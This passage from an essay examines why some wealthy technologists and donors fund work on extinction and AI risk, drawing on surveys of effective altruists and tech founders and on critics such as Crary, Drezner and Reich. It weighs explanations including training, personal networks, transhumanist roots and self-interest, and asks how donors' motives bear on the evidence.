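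People also disagree with the donors about how bad extinction would be. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested a version of Derek Parfit's comparison on 2,507 people. They asked whether the bigger difference was between no catastrophe and one that kills 80% of humanity, or between one that kills 80% and one that kills everyone. They counted anyone who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

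| What participants read first | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not tested |
| A description of a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues think that people who read only the three outcomes focus on the immediate victims. When the victims were zebras instead of humans, 44% of British participants found extinction uniquely bad, nearly twice the share who found human extinction uniquely bad. The researchers also questioned 71 people who work on reducing existential risk, and this group consistently found human extinction uniquely bad.

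Participants who scored higher on a cognitive reflection test, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. This fits the idea that the argument appeals to analytical people, but the link was modest, with odds ratios of 1.6 in the British sample and 1.2 in the American one (1 would mean no link). A short reminder about the future more than doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad in both samples. So what people are already thinking about may matter as much as how well they reason, and regular readers of a forum about the far future are reminded of it often.

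It is also unusual to accept premise 1, that a donor should seek the most good per dollar. Caviola, Schubert and Greene (2021), in *The psychology of (in)effective altruism*, conclude from a review of the research that most donors put personal preference ahead of effectiveness. They attribute this partly to donors seeing charity as a matter of taste, and partly to donors not knowing how much charities differ in effectiveness.

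Even people who care about strangers may not care about effectiveness. Vael Gates, who taught on a Stanford course called Preventing Human Extinction, summarises surveys that measured both "expansive altruism" and "effectiveness-focus". Among about 250 online participants, the average score was 4.4 on each scale. Only 14% scored 5 or more on both, and 3% scored 6 or more. If people need to score high on both to be interested in this kind of giving, few in any profession will be.

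### Effective altruists, founders and lawyers

*EA Survey 2019 Series* (Dullaghan, 2019) covers 2,513 effective altruists. Computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects of study. About 81% identified with consequentialism, as Tallinn does. Around 71% were men, 86% were not religious, and 72% placed themselves on the left or centre left.

The survey reached these respondents mainly through the movement's own media, so they aren't a random sample. It is also unclear how many were consequentialists before they joined. The figures cover the whole movement, including many people who don't make extinction risk their top priority.

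*Who gives effectively?* used a global survey of 536 people to compare those who had pledged at least a tenth of their lifetime income to effective charities with others from the same countries. The pledgers were more concerned about distant people and other beings, were more open to evidence against their own views, and enjoyed hard thinking more. They were also better at recognising fear in photographs of faces, which doesn't fit the stereotype of effective altruists as cold and calculating.

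Broockman and colleagues studied people much closer to the large donors. In February 2017 they approached 4,245 founders and chief executives of technology companies, and 691 replied, most of them millionaires. They were more liberal than their reputation. 83% supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes. Only 24% wanted government to do nothing except provide defence and police, compared with 44% of Democrats in the general public. But 82% thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74% wanted trade unions to have less influence.

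They also cared more than most Americans about people abroad. For example, 44% said that trade policy should put the wellbeing of foreigners ahead of that of Americans. Someone who gives little weight to national borders may find it easier to accept that distance in time doesn't matter either. This is a guess, because Broockman and colleagues studied politics, not charity or extinction.

Lawyers who work on existential risk are a useful comparison because most didn't make their careers in technology. Bliss's *Existential Advocacy* (2024) draws on interviews with 53 participants in this legal movement and observation of one of its organisations. It describes a culture that values uncertainty, careful deliberation and friendly disagreement, and a "priorities methodology" for choosing goals by formal comparison while trying to limit bias. These habits resemble Karnofsky's, so a community seems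 able to teach them to people from other professions. The lawyers have had less success outside the community. One interviewee said that lawmakers ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

None of this research compares large donors with equally rich people who don't give to the cause. The surveys cover online volunteers, students, members of a movement and ordinary millionaires, while perhaps a few dozen people have given most of the money. A proper test would need a list of founders with similar fortunes and ages, a record of what they studied and whom they knew, and the dates of their first gifts. Without such a test, the explanations below can be more or less plausible, but they remain unconfirmed.

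### Training and lucky bets

Tallinn has noticed that physicists are over-represented among the people he supports. In his interview with Edge, he says he studied physics to broaden his horizons after learning to program. He thinks physics teaches people to build their picture of the world out of curiosity rather than bend it to suit what they already believe. He also finds AI risk easier to explain to programmers, because AI is a computer program and he has to rely on metaphors with people who can't program.

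Tallinn's remark is about the whole field, not just its donors, and his contacts, such as Max Tegmark and Martin Rees, may have influenced it. Training also can't be the whole explanation, since Zuckerberg and Page know how to program and Ted Turner came from television.

If physicists and programmers are more receptive, it may be because their subjects attract people who already think in a certain way, rather than because of their training. Broockman and colleagues found that Stanford computer science students already shared many of the founders' political views, while biology students did not. Researchers could test this by asking students about extinction when they arrive at university and again when they graduate. If physics students are no more concerned than others when they arrive but are more concerned when they graduate, their training probably matters.

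How these donors made their money may also influence them. Someone who got rich from a company that nearly everyone expected to fail may be more willing to fund a charity with a small chance of success. But this experience is a poor guide to the odds. If 1,000 people each start a company with a 1% chance of making them rich, about ten will succeed. Only those ten will have a fortune to give away, so every donor in the group will remember a long shot that succeeded, even though about 990 failed.

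This explanation predicts that founders and venture investors give to existential risk more often than heirs do. It also predicts that founders and investors fund long shots in every cause, including cancer research and schools, so it explains a taste for hits-based giving better than it explains a preference for preventing extinction.

### Friends, forums and the posthuman future

Contact with particular people is the explanation that best fits the known histories. Tallinn met Yudkowsky, Buffett knew Nunn, and Karnofsky met AI researchers in San Francisco. A founder with the same education and wealth who never met these people might have given to a hospital instead. This would also explain why most founders don't fund work on existential risk, since most were never part of these circles.

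It is hard to tell whether the friendships cause the giving, because people join a forum about the future of AI if the subject already interests them. Contacts made by chance would be better evidence. If founders who happened to share an office or an investor with an early donor gave more often than similar founders who didn't, the contact itself probably had an effect.

The philosopher Alice Crary thinks the ideas that circulated in these groups were much older. *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI* (Crary, 2026) traces longtermism to transhumanism, the belief that technology will let people overcome ageing and disease and greatly increase their intelligence. As a graduate student, Nick Bostrom joined an email list run by transhumanists who called themselves Extropians. In 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil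 were on the same list, and in 2006 they and Peter Thiel started the Singularity Summit, a conference about AI that surpasses human intelligence.

On her account, Oxford philosophers later gave academic respectability to ideas that were already popular in Silicon Valley, so technology leaders found Bostrom and MacAskill familiar when they read them. Elon Musk called MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* "a close match for my philosophy". In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make the related argument that transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism are parts of a single ideology with roots in twentieth-century eugenics.

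The personal connections are real, but Crary overstates one part of the case. She writes that Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for threats to humanity's potential to develop into posthumanity, but the phrase she quotes comes from his description of one class of existential risk. His general definition is broader and would include a nuclear war that killed everyone, even if no posthuman future were possible. Still, posthumanity was important to how he classified disasters, and a reader who already hoped for such a future would have found the paper more compelling.

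If transhumanism explains the giving, donors should have shown an interest in life extension or space settlement before they gave, and should care less about dangers unrelated to a transhumanist future. Thiel fits the first prediction. Turner and Buffett don't fit the explanation, since they feared nuclear weapons. The same ideas also lead some technologists to want AI sooner, because they expect it to end disease and ageing. Transhumanism may therefore explain why people in Silicon Valley take powerful AI seriously, but not why some of them fund work to make it safer while others try to build it as fast as possible.

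### Flattery and self-interest

Saving humanity from a dangerous technology is a more attractive role for a programmer than paying taxes. Crary argues that effective altruism treats strategic investment as the model for all good giving. In her view, this encourages very rich people to see themselves as "the greatest altruists in human history" without having to consider whether the economy that made them rich is just. She quotes Musk as saying of his businesses, "They are philanthropy."

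Other critics complain that effective altruists take existing institutions for granted. Broi examines one version of this objection, in which donors miss chances for political change because each decides alone what would do the most good. Suppose two donors do 2 units of good if both fund a campaign, 1 unit if both fund ordinary charities, and none if they split. If each expects the other to choose ordinary charities, both will choose them and miss the better result. Broi replies that donors can talk to each other first, and that effective altruists often do. This is even easier when a handful of people provide most of the money. If those few donors don't fund economic reform, they probably either don't want it or don't expect it to work.

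Most founders in the 2017 survey supported higher taxes on the rich, which weakens the claim that technologists look for causes that leave their wealth alone. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, David Broockman said that self-interest surely explains some of the founders' political views but that their values matter too. The founders were much more opposed to regulation than to these taxes, so a founder who campaigns for strict rules on AI goes against the usual opinions of the industry and, if he owns shares in it, his own financial interest.

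The heads of the largest technology companies mostly played down the danger of extinction from AI. Some critics suspect that AI executives talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, but if that worked well, these companies' heads should have done it more than anyone. Sam Altman's statements also became less alarming as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before the company existed, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct.

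A cynic could say that fear helped attract money and staff in the early years, then became inconvenient once governments began to consider regulation. Altman's statements are consistent with this, but also with an honest change of mind. A donor's behaviour is easier to judge when the cause could cost him money, as in Tallinn's case.

### Private money and public control

Some critics worry about these donors' influence. Daniel Drezner, a political scientist who teaches a course on the end of the world, argued in 2024 that few organised groups take an interest in existential risk, so anyone willing to spend money can have an outsized influence on debate and policy. He thinks that rich people are free to worry about the far future because a near-term setback doesn't hurt them much, and that many of them get their ideas from bad science fiction.

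The field is so small that a single gift can transform an institute. Crary reports that Musk has given the Future of Life Institute $14 million and that Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it $650 million in 2021, which was most of its funding. Drezner cites a £13.3 million grant from Open Philanthropy to Bostrom's institute in 2018. He fears that scholars who depend on such donors will avoid criticising them, and asks other foundations to enter the field so that researchers have other sources of funding.

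Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked on existential risk, criticised the field in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that its most influential approach relies on moral views that most people don't share, and that it can lead to dangerous policies. They wanted a more diverse field and more democratic ways of deciding what to do about the risks. Their proposal matters most for measures that affect everyone, such as worldwide surveillance to stop people from making weapons. A donor who funds research on such a system has a say in a public decision without a mandate from voters.

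Public opinion doesn't clearly favour less spending, however. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans what share of the world's income should go to reducing the risk of extinction. The median answer was 11%, while the median guess at current spending was 2%. When asked about extinction alone, 63% agreed that preventing it should be society's very highest priority, though another sample ranked it sixth of eight issues. Donors can reasonably claim that the public wants this work done, but not that the public chose AI over other dangers or chose them to run the work. Americans thought governments were much better placed to reduce the risk than influential individuals or non-profits.

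In *Just Giving* (2018), the political philosopher Rob Reich describes a large foundation as an exercise of power by the rich that answers to neither customers nor voters, and that American taxpayers subsidise through tax relief. Like Karnofsky, though, he thinks freedom from customers and voters lets a foundation try things that companies and governments won't. He thinks foundations can be justified if they use that freedom to run long-term social experiments, which the public can then adopt or reject.

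Work on existential risk fits the first half of this defence very well, since it has a long horizon and few paying customers, but it fits the second half less well. Voters can look at the results of a trial of a new kind of school and decide whether to pay for more, but they can't check whether a grant lowered the chance of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point. Reich's case is stronger for grants that produce something the public can inspect, such as a method for testing AI models or a cheaper way to detect new viruses.

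In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) defends the movement's work with billionaires by arguing that, since billionaires exist, it is better if they spend their money on things that help people. Someone can hold this view and still campaign for an economy without billionaires. If billionaires' giving did more harm than good, they should pay the money to the government instead, but that would itself be a conclusion about how to do the most good. Chappell thinks that even if their fortunes are illegitimate, this is a reason for them to give as well as possible rather than follow their whims.

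Critics say that effective altruism gives the rich "moral cover" by making them look good. He argues that attacks on it can also make people who give nothing feel better about themselves. If a critic persuades one person not to donate $50,000 a year to charities that save a life for about $5,000, roughly ten people a year will die as a result.

That figure comes from global health charities, so we can infer little from it about existential risk. Chappell also explicitly sets aside Drezner's concern that reliance on a few billionaires distorts the organisations they fund. His reply shows that billionaires should give well, but doesn't settle how many of a field's decisions should depend on them.

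### When motives count as evidence

An argument can be sound even if people accept it for bad reasons. If Musk liked longtermism only because it flattered him, that would not change how many people might live in the future. Chappell similarly answers critics who dislike longtermism because of its supporters by pointing out that Hitler's vegetarianism is no reason to torture animals. Critics can have self-interested motives too, and Chappell notes that some complain about losing grants to projects that effective altruists prefer.

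People's motives matter more when outsiders can't check their claims. Any astronomer can check a count of large asteroids, so it matters little who paid for the telescope. But the estimate that $1 billion would remove 1% of the risk from AI rests on judgement, and readers who can't check it have good reason to ask what the people making it would gain if others believed it. They also have reason to trust an estimate more if it goes against the interests of the people who made it.

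The donors' backgrounds also affect how strongly their agreement supports the argument. Suppose the odds that an argument is sound double when we learn that one careful person accepts it. If ten people examined it independently and all accepted it, the odds would rise by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, but if nine of them took the first person's word for it, the odds would only double. The early donors fall in between. Tallinn tried hard to refute the argument and Karnofsky rejected it for years, but both first encountered it through Yudkowsky's circle, and many of the same people later influenced them. A physicist or an economist who reached the same conclusion without having met any of them would add more support than another donor from the same circle.
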